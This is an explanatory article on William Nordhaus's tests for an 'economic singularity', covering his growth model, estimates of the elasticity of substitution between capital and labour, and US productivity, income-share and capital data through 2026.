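# William Nordhaus's empirical tests for an approaching economic singularity

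## Nordhaus's question and the growth model behind it

The American economist William Nordhaus used the term "economic singularity" for a state in which rapid progress in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) makes economic growth accelerate without limit. The word "singularity" comes from computer science, where it usually means the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and start designing their own successors. The mathematician Irving Good described this prospect in 1965. Nordhaus thought the computer scientists had left out the economics, since computers can improve very quickly while the economy grows much as before. He wanted to know under what conditions rapid progress in computing would lead to accelerating economic growth, and whether ordinary economic statistics would show it coming.

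Most economists know Nordhaus for his work on climate. He shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, and his half recognized his work bringing climate change into long-run macroeconomics. He died on 30 October 2026 at 85, as EconoTimes' *William Nordhaus, Nobel Laureate Who Modeled Climate's Economic Effects, Dies at 85* (2026) reported. He also studied the history of computing costs. In 2007 he published a study of two centuries of productivity growth in computing, and the singularity paper starts from the same kind of record.

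*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* exists in three versions. The first, Nordhaus (2015), was a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, with a disclaimer that it was not a tract for or against the singularity. The January 2017 revision, Nordhaus (2017), kept the equations of the growth model but changed the list of tests. In it, Nordhaus also dropped his earlier claim that consumer demand could lead to a singularity, leaving production as the only possible source. The journal article, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he called his conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative" and presented the tests as a source of early warning.

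### Why cheap computing need not mean fast growth

The case for a singularity begins with the falling cost of computation. In the 2017 version, Nordhaus put the fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation at 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Taken literally, that would make a computation about 10²⁴ times cheaper over the period, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that computing is now "millions of billions" of times faster and cheaper than the best human calculators of the nineteenth century. The figure makes more sense as the yearly rise in computations per dollar, which compounds to a factor of roughly 5 × 10¹³. Either way, no other important good has fallen in price like this, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec extended the trend to a point where machines match and then surpass the human brain.

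Nordhaus replied that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People cannot eat what their phones produce, and nearly every product takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Growth in the whole economy is an average of growth in its parts, weighted by their economic value. A good that accounts for 2% of spending and improves by 10% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. For computing to drive growth in the whole economy, its share of spending has to rise.

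Whether it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. Suppose tea becomes 10% cheaper relative to coffee. If a café's customers respond by drinking about 20% more tea for each cup of coffee, the elasticity is two, and tea takes a larger part of the bill even though each cup costs less. If the ratio rises by only 5%, the elasticity is one half and tea's part of the bill shrinks. At an elasticity of one, tea's part of the bill stays the same. Economists call substitution "elastic" above one and "inelastic" below it.

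If information and everything else in the economy are elastic substitutes, the falling price of information draws spending towards it. Average growth then rises, because information is the part of the economy that improves fastest. If they are inelastic substitutes, spending shifts away from information. Information becomes almost free but adds almost nothing to growth, because the things it cannot replace take up nearly the whole budget. The same logic applies to what households buy and to what firms use in production, but it leads to growth without limit only in production.

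Before Nordhaus, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. He argued that when an innovation lets firms make a product with less labour or capital, the product costs less than it sells for at the old wage and interest rate. Competition then bids up wages, interest or both until the gap closes. Because he thought savers would supply capital at a nearly constant interest rate, he concluded that workers would collect almost all of the gain. In the 2015 version of his paper, Nordhaus traced Simon's mistake to a further assumption, that capital's share of national income would stay about constant. Computers that could do everything people do would raise that share, which would change the growth calculation.

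### The model

Nordhaus worked this out in a standard textbook growth model with one modification. The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or invest. It has two inputs. One is information capital, K: computers, communication equipment, software and similar assets. The other, L, goes by the name of labour but stands in for every other input as well. Output is

Y = F(AK, L)

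where A measures the quality of information technology. A computer that is twice as good counts as two computers, so AK is the effective quantity of information capital, while K alone counts capital by the output that people gave up to build it. Society saves a fixed fraction s of output and invests it, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year:

change in K = sY − δK

Labour grows at a constant rate n, and technology A, the model's only form of technical progress, improves at a constant rate h.

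Write g( ) for a growth rate. Output growth is then a weighted sum of the growth of the two inputs:

g(Y) = α[h + g(K)] + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Nobody can observe it directly, but under perfect competition it equals capital's share of national income, and government statisticians do publish that. Dividing the investment equation by K gives g(K) = sY/K − δ, and so

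g(Y) = α[h + sY/K − δ] + (1 − α)n

With h large, effective capital soon outgrows labour. What α does in response depends on the elasticity of substitution, and there are three possibilities.

With an elasticity below one, α falls towards zero, and so does the first term of the equation. Output growth then falls to n, the growth rate of the labour force, so growth in output per person approaches zero. Similarly, a taxi firm that needs a driver for each car eventually stops benefiting from better and cheaper cars. The model exaggerates the stagnation because Nordhaus allowed for no progress outside information technology. The case establishes that progress in information technology alone eventually stops raising incomes.

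An elasticity of exactly one keeps α constant. The economy then settles on a path along which output and capital grow at the same rate, and solving the equation for that rate gives

g(Y) = n + [α/(1 − α)]h

With a capital share of one third, a constant labour force and technology that improves by 10% a year, output grows by 5% a year indefinitely. That is fast for a rich country, but the growth rate does not rise.

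Above one, α climbs towards one and labour drops out of the equation. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK with c a constant, which means that Y/K equals cA. Since A grows at rate h, so does Y/K. Output growth approaches

g(Y) = h + sY/K − δ

and the middle term never stops rising. Some invented numbers give the feel of it. Let h be 10%, the saving rate 20% and depreciation 5%, and start at a point where capital already takes nearly all income and a year's output is half the capital stock. Growth is then 10 + 10 − 5 = 15% a year. Y/K doubles about every seven years, so seven years later growth is 25%, after another seven it is 45%, and after seven more 85%.

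The acceleration in these numbers comes from reinvestment and doesn't require inventors to work any faster, since h is 10% throughout. Each unit of saved output buys more productive capital than the unit before, and part of the output from that capital is reinvested in capital that is more productive still. If the stock of capital were fixed, growth would rise to h and stay there. For the same reason, a shift in consumer spending towards fast-improving goods can lift growth only as far as the rate of the fastest sector.

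### Seventy quiet years

The result surprised Nordhaus enough that he ran a simulation to check that he had not made a mistake or described something that would happen only millennia from now. He held labour constant, let technology improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. The 10% is far below his figure for raw computation, but close to the rate at which information-processing equipment had been getting cheaper relative to other consumer goods, according to the 2015 version. In the simulation, little happens for decades. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and after roughly 70 years it goes, in his words, "off the charts". His working date for the singularity is when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than four years.

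The long delay follows from the elasticity. When the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. With an elasticity of 1.25, that multiplier is one fifth, so if effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year, the ratio rises by 3% a year and takes 23 years to double. At the same growth rate, doubling takes about 97 years with an elasticity of 1.05 and about nine with an elasticity of two. An elasticity only slightly above one therefore still leads to a take-off, but so late that the result has little practical meaning. Nordhaus noted that slower technical progress also delays the take-off without preventing it.

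His second surprise was that wages are growing at 200% a year by year 80, even as labour's share of income approaches zero. Both can happen because wages in this type of model grow at 1/σ times the rate of output per worker, or four fifths of that rate when σ is 1.25. Workers therefore grow rich at unprecedented speed while falling steadily behind the owners of capital. Nordhaus compared their income to crumbs from an increasingly huge mountain of cake. In the 2017 version he called the outcome "the euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting a phrase from John Maynard Keynes, and said that who owned the capital would depend on politics, taxes and inheritance.

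That picture assumes there is only one kind of labour. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but an imperfect one for skilled workers. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of capital, and only skilled workers benefit from the boom. His historical parallel was the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until adding machines arrived. He acknowledged that computers might instead replace doctors and professors first.

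In the same discussion, Nordhaus wrote that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. This does not fit his model, in which the gross return on a unit of capital is αY/K. When α approaches one and Y/K rises at rate h, that return increases without limit. Returns fall in the inelastic case, the one Keynes had in mind.

### Unbounded growth and infinite output

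In Nordhaus's elastic case, the growth rate eventually exceeds any given number, but output is finite at every date. The logarithm of output rises roughly in proportion to e^(ht), which makes output an exponential of an exponential. Because output never becomes infinite, he needed a growth-rate threshold, such as 20%, to put a date on the singularity.

Other models do have such a day. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, supposed that the speed at which engineers improve AI depends on how intelligent the engineers are. So long as the engineers are human, AI grows exponentially. Once AI matches them and takes over the job, its level A follows

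dA/dt = kA²

whose solution, counting time from the takeover, is A = 1/(1/A₀ − kt). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), and there A is infinite. In his illustration computing performance doubles every 18 months and humans begin 100 times ahead of machines. Parity takes about ten years, and infinity only about two more. Kendiukhov did not believe that anything physical becomes infinite; he used the vertical line to stand for a change of regime. He also pointed out that Nordhaus, in the 2015 paper, does not distinguish this finite-time singularity from the slower kind.

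The distinction matters because the two come from different mechanisms. Kendiukhov's A speeds up its own growth, while Nordhaus's A improves at a fixed rate h, so a richer economy with more capable machines does not speed up research. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson observed that growth accelerates in the 2015 version "even though the rate of innovation never changes".

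In both early versions, Nordhaus also sketched an alternative model, in the tradition of his fellow laureate Romer, in which the yearly addition to knowledge depends on the resources that go into research, raised to a power β. If β is greater than one, growth tends to infinity, and if β is also constant, it does so by a finite date. He did not pursue this model because productivity growth had not accelerated and because the model assumes that research does not run into diminishing returns. In the 2017 version he added that fast growth in this model comes from the production of technology, whereas in his own it comes from the replacement of labour by information.

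The model is narrow even as an account of replacement. Better technology makes existing information capital more effective, but the elasticity stays the same, and AI never takes over a task that only people could do before. Aghion, Jones and Jones model that process in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They divide production into many tasks with an elasticity below one between them, so that the slowest tasks hold back the rest, and let machines gradually take over more tasks. Automation then works differently from a rise in A. It concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks, which in effect makes labour more productive, and it spreads the existing capital more thinly.

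In their example, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate indefinitely and capital's share levels off at around one third. An elasticity below one stops growth per person in Nordhaus's model but not in this example, because machines keep taking over tasks from people.

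## Estimates of how easily information replaces other goods and inputs

Nordhaus looked for substitution first in household spending, where economists already had a theory of why growth might slow down. In the 1960s William Baumol, partly in work with William Bowen on the performing arts, observed that some activities gain little from technical progress. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep pace with wages in industries where output per hour rises, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences keep buying tickets, slow-improving sectors take up a growing share of total spending and lower average growth, an effect known as the cost disease. In the reverse case, which Nordhaus called "Baumol's cost euphoria", people buy so much more of the goods that are getting cheaper that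 fast-improving sectors gain share and average growth rises.

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus reduced the matter to two goods, information and handicrafts, which firms make from the same input. Productivity grows at rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts, so under competition the relative price of information falls at h₁ − h₂ a year. With an elasticity of substitution σ, the relative quantity that people buy rises at σ(h₁ − h₂). Subtract the fall in price from the rise in quantity, and the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at

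(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

Nordhaus's example was computers, which had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year relative to other consumption. With an elasticity of 1.25, their relative share grows by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5% a year, so a share of 2.0% in 2000 becomes about 2.6% ten years later. He noted that this was almost exactly what had happened. The match doesn't establish that the elasticity was 1.25, since new uses for computers or rising incomes could also have raised the share. An extra 0.6% of spending on a good that improves by 10% a year adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth, and at the same pace computers would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending. Even then, consumption growth would be an average of h₁ and h₂, so it could not exceed h₁, the higher rate.

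### Spending shares and prices since 1929

Nordhaus examined how demand had responded to price changes, using official US consumption data for up to 90 categories, starting in 1929. He regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price, both in logarithms. A coefficient of zero corresponds to a price elasticity of demand of one. A positive coefficient means that goods lose share as they get cheaper, which is the cost disease. With all periods pooled, the coefficient was 0.19, which was statistically significant and equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.8.

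The pooled figure masks a fall in the coefficient from 0.90 for 1948–69 to 0.06 for 1969–90 and −0.17 for 1990–2013. The last value has the sign cost euphoria requires, but it is not significant (p = 0.118). The table's entry for 1929–48 contains an error. It lists p = 0.012 with a t-statistic of 1.10, but with 48 observations that t-statistic would give a p-value near 0.28. The row below also lists p = 0.012, so a copying error seems likely.

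Nordhaus also had to assume that the effects of income on demand are unrelated to price trends. People may want more health care as they grow richer, for example, and its relative price has also risen. Their extra spending would then appear in the regression as insensitivity to price. In any case, the drag on consumption growth was small, about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus also examined six categories related to information technology over 1990–2012. All six got cheaper, but only three gained a larger share of spending. Internet services gained the most, while video and photographic equipment lost share. The six categories' combined share rose, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

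### Capital against labour

For a singularity, the elasticity that matters is the one between inputs in production. Economists have mostly estimated it for capital as a whole against labour. They face a problem that more data of the same kind will not solve. With a constant elasticity σ and inputs that earn what they contribute to output,

(capital's income)/(labour's income) = c × (b × K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

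where c is a constant, K/L is the quantity of capital per hour of work, and b measures how much technical progress has raised the effectiveness of capital relative to that of labour. Statisticians can measure incomes and quantities, but nobody observes b.

Suppose that capital per hour doubles and the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by 15%. If technical progress has favoured neither input, b is unchanged and σ must be 1.25. But a σ of 0.5 fits the same figures equally well if progress has made labour about 2.3 times more effective relative to capital. An economist with only these figures cannot tell whether machines replace workers easily or replace them poorly while workers become much more productive. In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates if σ is 1.25, but the economy stagnates if it is 0.5.

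The usual solution is to assume something about b. Nordhaus ran two sets of regressions on the US non-farm business sector, one with b held constant and one with a time trend, which lets technical progress favour one input at a steady rate.

| Period | Elasticity without a time trend | Elasticity with a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–65 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

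Including the trend lowers the estimated elasticity from above one to below one, both for the whole period and for the years since 1965. If the trend is left out, any lasting rise in capital's share alongside rising capital per hour counts as evidence of easy substitution. Including it attributes the steady part of that movement to technology, so the elasticity has to be estimated from fluctuations around the trend. Neither assumption is obviously right, since technical progress could have favoured labour in some decades and capital in others.

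The estimate of 1.19 is less precise than it appears. By the ordinary calculation it is well above one, but errors in such a series tend to persist from year to year. When Nordhaus corrected for that, the estimate rose to 1.27 with a standard error of 0.17, too large to rule out a value of one. He also took the quantities of capital and labour as given, although firms presumably buy more of whatever input technology is improving. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) concludes that neglecting this link biases the estimated elasticity upward, whether its true value is above or below one.

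The studies Nordhaus cited disagree as much as his own regressions do. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey found that the weight of the evidence supported a value below one. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman linked the worldwide fall in labour's share of income to cheaper investment goods and estimated a value of about 1.25, which Nordhaus used in his simulation. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, also in 2014, used micro data to estimate a value of 0.7 for US manufacturing.

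A much larger body of estimates has since suggested that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, close enough to one to explain why so many economists assume that value. But the noisier estimates tended to be larger. Noise alone should push results down as often as up, so the pattern suggests that low and insignificant results often go unpublished. Correcting for this selection reduced the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods, mainly comparisons across industries instead of countries and the use of data on the return to capital, reduced it further to 0.3, with an upper confidence limit of 0.6.

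Gechert and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of "better" methods is partly a matter of judgement, but correcting for publication bias alone lowers the average estimate to well below one. They also found that assumptions about technical change made little systematic difference across the literature, whereas including a trend in Nordhaus's regressions changes the estimate by about 0.4. This is probably partly because he uses a single national series, in which capital per hour rises fairly steadily, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a trend. Data on many industries allow more comparisons.

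### Information capital

These estimates cover capital in general, most of which is buildings and ordinary machinery. The model is about information capital, which may replace labour more or less easily than other capital does. Nordhaus had only one major earlier study of information capital, by Dewan and Min in 1997, and its estimate was slightly above one but too imprecise to distinguish from one. He therefore made a rough calculation from the US national accounts. If a type of capital gets cheaper and its share in the value of the capital stock still rises, firms must have increased their holdings by more than the price fell, and the elasticity is above one.

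This method gives an elasticity over 1929–2015 of 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property products, which include software and research and development. But the equipment figure fell over time, from 1.70 in 1965–89 to 1.03 in 1989–2000 and 0.71 in 2000–15. In that last period, the elasticity was 0.60 for both computers and communication equipment, while software's was still above one, at 1.25. The price of computers kept falling after 2000, but firms no longer bought enough additional computing power to maintain its share of the capital stock.

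These figures deserve less confidence than the regressions. They are ratios of changes between two dates, without standard errors, and they become meaningless when a price barely moves, as with research and development, which gets an elasticity of 387 for 1989–2000. They also measure how easily information capital replaces other capital, while the growth model depends on how easily it replaces everything else, especially labour. A company that buys servers instead of a warehouse raises the figure without replacing any workers.

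Aum and Shin's *Is Software Eating the World?*, a later study of Korean firms, splits capital into equipment and software and estimates an elasticity of substitution with labour of 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software. These are close to the 0.5 and 1.7 in the preliminary draft of 2022. The difference between equipment and software could explain why economists who study the fall in labour's share infer an elasticity above one from national data, while most firm-level studies find one below it, since both groups were averaging two kinds of capital that behave differently. It also resembles the difference between computers and software in Nordhaus's figures for 2000–15.

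An elasticity of 1.6 would bring a take-off much closer if it applied to all information capital. With effective capital per worker growing by 15% a year, the ratio of capital's income to labour's would double about every 12 years, compared with 23 years at an elasticity of 1.25. But the estimate comes from one country, where software did more than replace workers. Aum and Shin attributed two thirds of the fall in labour's share in Korea between 1990 and 2018 to software, and found that higher markups mattered as much as substitution. A higher markup, the margin of price over cost, reduces labour's share even when no machine replaces a worker. Nordhaus's regressions treat all income other than labour's as the return to capital, so rising markups would look like easy substitution in his results.

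How easily information technology replaces labour also depends on workers' skill and sex. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020) estimates this for information and communication technology in the OECD countries, most of them rich. Such capital substitutes most easily for unskilled men, followed by unskilled women, skilled men and skilled women. Allowing for technical change that favours particular inputs left these results essentially unchanged, so they are more robust in this respect than Nordhaus's regressions. The ranking supports his scenario in which computers replace unskilled workers first, though the data cover older information technology.

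### AI and the limits of a constant elasticity

For AI, economists still mostly assume the elasticity of substitution rather than estimate it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, treats the elasticity between AI capital and labour as its key parameter. It cites Oberfield and Raval's later estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, but warns that these concern traditional capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) tries values from 1.5 to 10. In its model, better AI raises wages when the elasticity is below about one divided by capital's share of income, and lowers them when it is above. These values are all greater than one, so the exercise leaves out the case in which Nordhaus's model stagnates.

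Measuring the elasticity would require data on what AI capital earns and what it costs to use. National accounts record both badly, according to Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) in *Is Software Eating the World?*, which is not the Korean paper of the same title. This is partly because a company that rents AI through cloud computing uses capital it does not own, and the accounts do not always treat the payment as a use of capital. These errors would carry over into any estimate based on the recorded figures.

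Even a precise estimate of the elasticity would describe only the conditions in which it was measured. Nordhaus's take-off requires the elasticity to stay above one while information capital grows without limit relative to labour, far beyond anything in the data. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, illustrate how extreme the results of this assumption can be. In their example of two industries that buy inputs from each other, with an elasticity of 1.5, a productivity gain of about two thirds in both industries drives prices to zero. They traced such results to the unlimited substitution built into the production function. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that a high elasticity can fall as AI does more of the work, because production has several stages and the least replaceable ones begin to hold back the rest. Nordhaus wrote that there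 was no reason for the elasticity to be constant over time.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the elasticity first among the six indicators in Nordhaus's 2021 article, but leaves it out of its own monthly tracker because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.

In the summary of his 2017 tests, Nordhaus marked the elasticity between capital and labour "ambiguous" and wrote that "the data speak softly if at all". For capital as a whole, that rating now looks too favourable to the singularity hypothesis, because the corrected estimates are far below one. For information capital, "ambiguous" is still a fair description. The estimate for Korean software is above one, but his own figure for recent US computing equipment is below one, and neither measures how readily AI replaces the whole range of human work.

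## Productivity, income shares, capital and prices: the trend tests

Because estimates of the elasticity are so uncertain, Nordhaus also looked for the effects that an elasticity above one should have on ordinary economic statistics. The first version of his paper has seven tests. In the 2017 revision he dropped two of them, the price of capital goods relative to wages and the growth of real wages, and moved the data to an appendix. He also added a test of the elasticity itself, for a total of six. The 2021 article covers the same six subjects, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's list.

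| Version | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 working paper | Seven | Five negative, two positive |
| 2017 revision | Six | Three negative, one ambiguous, two weakly positive |
| 2021 article | Six | Tentative overall conclusion that the singularity is not near |

Capital's share of national income and information capital's share of all capital were the two positive tests in both 2015 and 2017. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus put the singularity about a century or more away.

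### Productivity and wages

Faster productivity growth is the most direct sign, though Nordhaus warned that it could have other causes. He relied mainly on growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. In the United States it rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, and he called the test "decidedly negative".

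Total factor productivity would be a weak signal even if his model were right. Subtracting the contributions of capital growth, αg(K), and labour growth, (1 − α)n, from the model's output growth leaves αh, capital's share times the rate of technical progress. This remainder rises only as capital's share rises, and it can never exceed h, which is 10% in the simulation, however fast output grows. It can be smaller still if statisticians count a better computer as more capital, because part of the progress is then recorded as growth in inputs. Output per hour of work has no such ceiling, so it is the more informative series.

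Neither series shows a break. The period averages below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs in the private nonfarm business*. For 2025, total factor productivity comes from the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), and output per unit of capital comes from FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Labour productivity for 2025 comes from Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), which reports official data for a slightly broader sector.

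| US growth, % a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Output per unit of capital | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Some observers still saw a take-off in 2025. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that productivity growth had doubled that year as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, firms adopting a new technology first spend money and effort on training and reorganization, which lowers measured productivity, and benefit later. But official productivity growth for 2025 was 2.1%, only about 40% above the 2007–19 average and below the 2000–07 average.

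Part of the excitement may have come from early estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised labour productivity growth at 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025, but a later release lowered this to 1.8%. Quartz (2026) reported a revised figure of 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026. The J-curve could still explain weak numbers now and strong ones later, but it doesn't make the 2025 data evidence of a take-off.

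The model ties wage growth to growth in output per worker, so wages should accelerate along with productivity, and the wage test largely repeats the productivity test. Nordhaus used the real product wage, hourly pay adjusted for the prices of what firms sell. In private business it grew by 2.3% a year in 1960–90, 2.6% in 1990–2000 and only 1.5% in 2000–13.

More recent wage figures are erratic. Real hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, and hourly compensation before adjusting for inflation rose by 6.3%. The unadjusted figure was 2.1% in the next quarter.

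### Gains that the statistics miss

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected to all such figures because he thought devices, apps and other digital innovations were causing an explosion of productivity that economists had no good way to measure. Nordhaus agreed that official statistics understate some gains. The camera in an iPhone 6, for example, cost about $20 but took pictures about as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. As of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for the quality of mobile phones. Nordhaus roughly estimated the benefit from the resulting increase in photographs at $25 billion a year.

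He doubted that such errors could hide a singularity, because businesses made 77% of information technology purchases in 2002. If statisticians underrate the software an airline uses, the benefit still appears in their figures when the airline carries more passengers with the same planes and crews. This argument works well for services that firms use up in production, but less well for computers they buy as investment. Investment is part of GDP, so underrating the computers' quality also understates output.

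Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumed that the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound. He calculated that this would lower measured aggregate growth by 0.025% a year, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%, so the figure in both the 2015 and 2017 versions is ten times too small.

The correction weakens his remark that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, because a quarter of a percentage point is substantial next to total factor productivity growth of 1.0% a year. But it doesn't support the singularity hypothesis. A constant error lowers measured growth by the same amount every year, so the error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing.

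Nordhaus also checked industries outside information technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that used them would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would accelerate. He compared productivity growth in 1987–2000 with growth in 2000–14, concentrating on industries whose output is fairly easy to measure. Computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growing 7.6% a year over the whole period, but that growth slowed from 11.0% a year in the first period to 4.5% in the second. Productivity accelerated in only 14 of the 34 industries and sectors in his table.

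Those 14 include the information sector and all four of its listed branches, from publishing to data processing. Varian could have cited them, but they are hardly outside information technology, and the acceleration did not extend to most of the industries that buy their products. The test is also weak because finance and health care, where AI might have large effects, are among the industries whose output is hardest to measure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves unmeasured productivity out of its tracker because there are no regular estimates, but plans to add it later.

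### Capital's share and the year 2100

As machines replace people in the model, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Nordhaus measured this share as all income other than labour's, which includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, although part of those earnings is pay for their work. By this measure, capital's share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by close to 0.5 a year since 2000. He considered these figures an upper bound because other economists had attributed much of the rise to housing or measurement problems.

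Nordhaus dates the singularity by extrapolating the trend in capital's share of income. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share passes about 80%. From about 41%, the share would have to rise 39 points, which would take 83 years at 0.47 points a year. He gave the date as 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on which years the regression covers.

The model implies that capital's share of income follows a curve, though a straight line is a convenient assumption. When effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate, the ratio of capital's income to labour's also grows at a constant rate. That ratio was about 0.69 at the start, when capital's share was 41%, and has to reach 4. If the share initially rises by 0.47 points a year, the ratio grows by about 1.9% a year and would reach 4 in 90 years. The straight line and the curve give similar dates because both assume that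 capital accumulation does not speed up.

The figure of 0.47 appears to be the change in the trend after 2000. Adding it to the earlier trend of −0.02 points a year gives a rise in the share of about 0.45 points a year. For non-farm business, which Nordhaus considered better measured, the sum is 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32 points a year, and at that rate a rise of 39 points would take about 122 years.

The share has continued to rise since then. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated it "strong evidence" of transformation, its highest category. The Lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, simulates how the series would have fluctuated if the trend had stopped in 2010, and compares the latest year with the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong. A share that was already rising before 2010 can therefore get this rating just by continuing to rise, and the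 Lab describes the rise as a continuation of the historical trend.

### Capital per unit of output

Nordhaus expected the quality-adjusted capital stock to grow ever faster relative to output. Instead, the ratio for private fixed assets fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12. Information-processing equipment did grow faster than output, but the difference in growth rates fell from 6.4% a year in 1960–90 to 3.9% in 2000–12. For software, it fell from 18.2% to 3.2%.

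This result undermines the positive verdict on capital's share, because the model ties the two together. With a constant elasticity σ,

α = a × (AK/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where a is a constant and AK/Y is effective capital per unit of output. At an elasticity of 1.25 the exponent is one fifth. Doubling capital's share, from 41% to 82%, therefore requires effective capital per unit of output to rise 2⁵ = 32-fold. A rise in the share of 0.47 points a year from 41% is a proportional rise of about 1.1%, for which the capital-output ratio would have to grow by 5.7% a year. It was falling.

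A higher elasticity lowers the required growth, to 2.3% a year when σ is two, but the ratio must rise whenever σ is above one. Unless the statistics miss an enormous improvement in the quality of capital, something other than Nordhaus's mechanism raised capital's share. Higher markups and housing are obvious candidates. Nordhaus acknowledged that economists did not understand the rise in capital's share well enough to link it to rapid progress in information technology.

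In the model, a single quantity, effective capital per worker, determines capital's share, output per worker, wages and the capital-output ratio, and all four should rise together. The tests therefore can't be counted as independent evidence for or against a singularity. If only one of the four rises, that is better evidence that the model doesn't describe the economy than that a take-off has begun.

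The capital-output test also has its own problem, because the ratio can stop rising even as output growth becomes explosive. Capital's share cannot exceed 100%, so the equation limits the total rise in effective capital per unit of output to about 86-fold from a starting share of 41%, and the ratio then levels off. If K instead measures capital at cost, without adjusting for better quality, the ratio eventually falls because each dollar of investment buys ever more productive machines. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the test because capital might pile up before automation raises output much, but each unit of capital would later produce more and more.

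Even the current direction of the capital–output ratio depends on how capital is measured. The official series for output per unit of capital fell by 0.7% a year from 1990 to 2007, so capital per unit of output was rising while Nordhaus's ratio fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each type of asset by the income it earns. Computers wear out quickly and must earn back their cost within a few years, so they get more weight than they would if assets were weighted by value. By this measure, the rise in capital per unit of output slowed to about 0.1% a year in 2019–24 and stayed there in 2025, whereas a model of accelerating accumulation predicts that it would speed up.

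### Information capital and the data-centre boom

The last of Nordhaus's positive signs is the share of information capital in the value of all private capital, which should approach 100%. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. More than half of the intellectual property in 2012 was research and development, which includes work unrelated to computing. Equipment's share fell from 4.5% in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012, which surprised Nordhaus.

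At the average growth rate for 1960–2012, about 1.5% a year, the combined share would reach 80% after roughly 137 years. At the slower rate since 1990, it would take more than four centuries. The 80% threshold also applies only loosely here, because Nordhaus took it from capital's share of income. A threshold for information's share of capital cannot be derived from his model, since all capital in it is information capital.

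The Stanford Digital Economy Lab later found that information-processing equipment's share of business equipment had returned to its early-2000s levels, and rated this "mild evidence". It rated the share of software and research in business capital "strong evidence", again based on its long upward trend.

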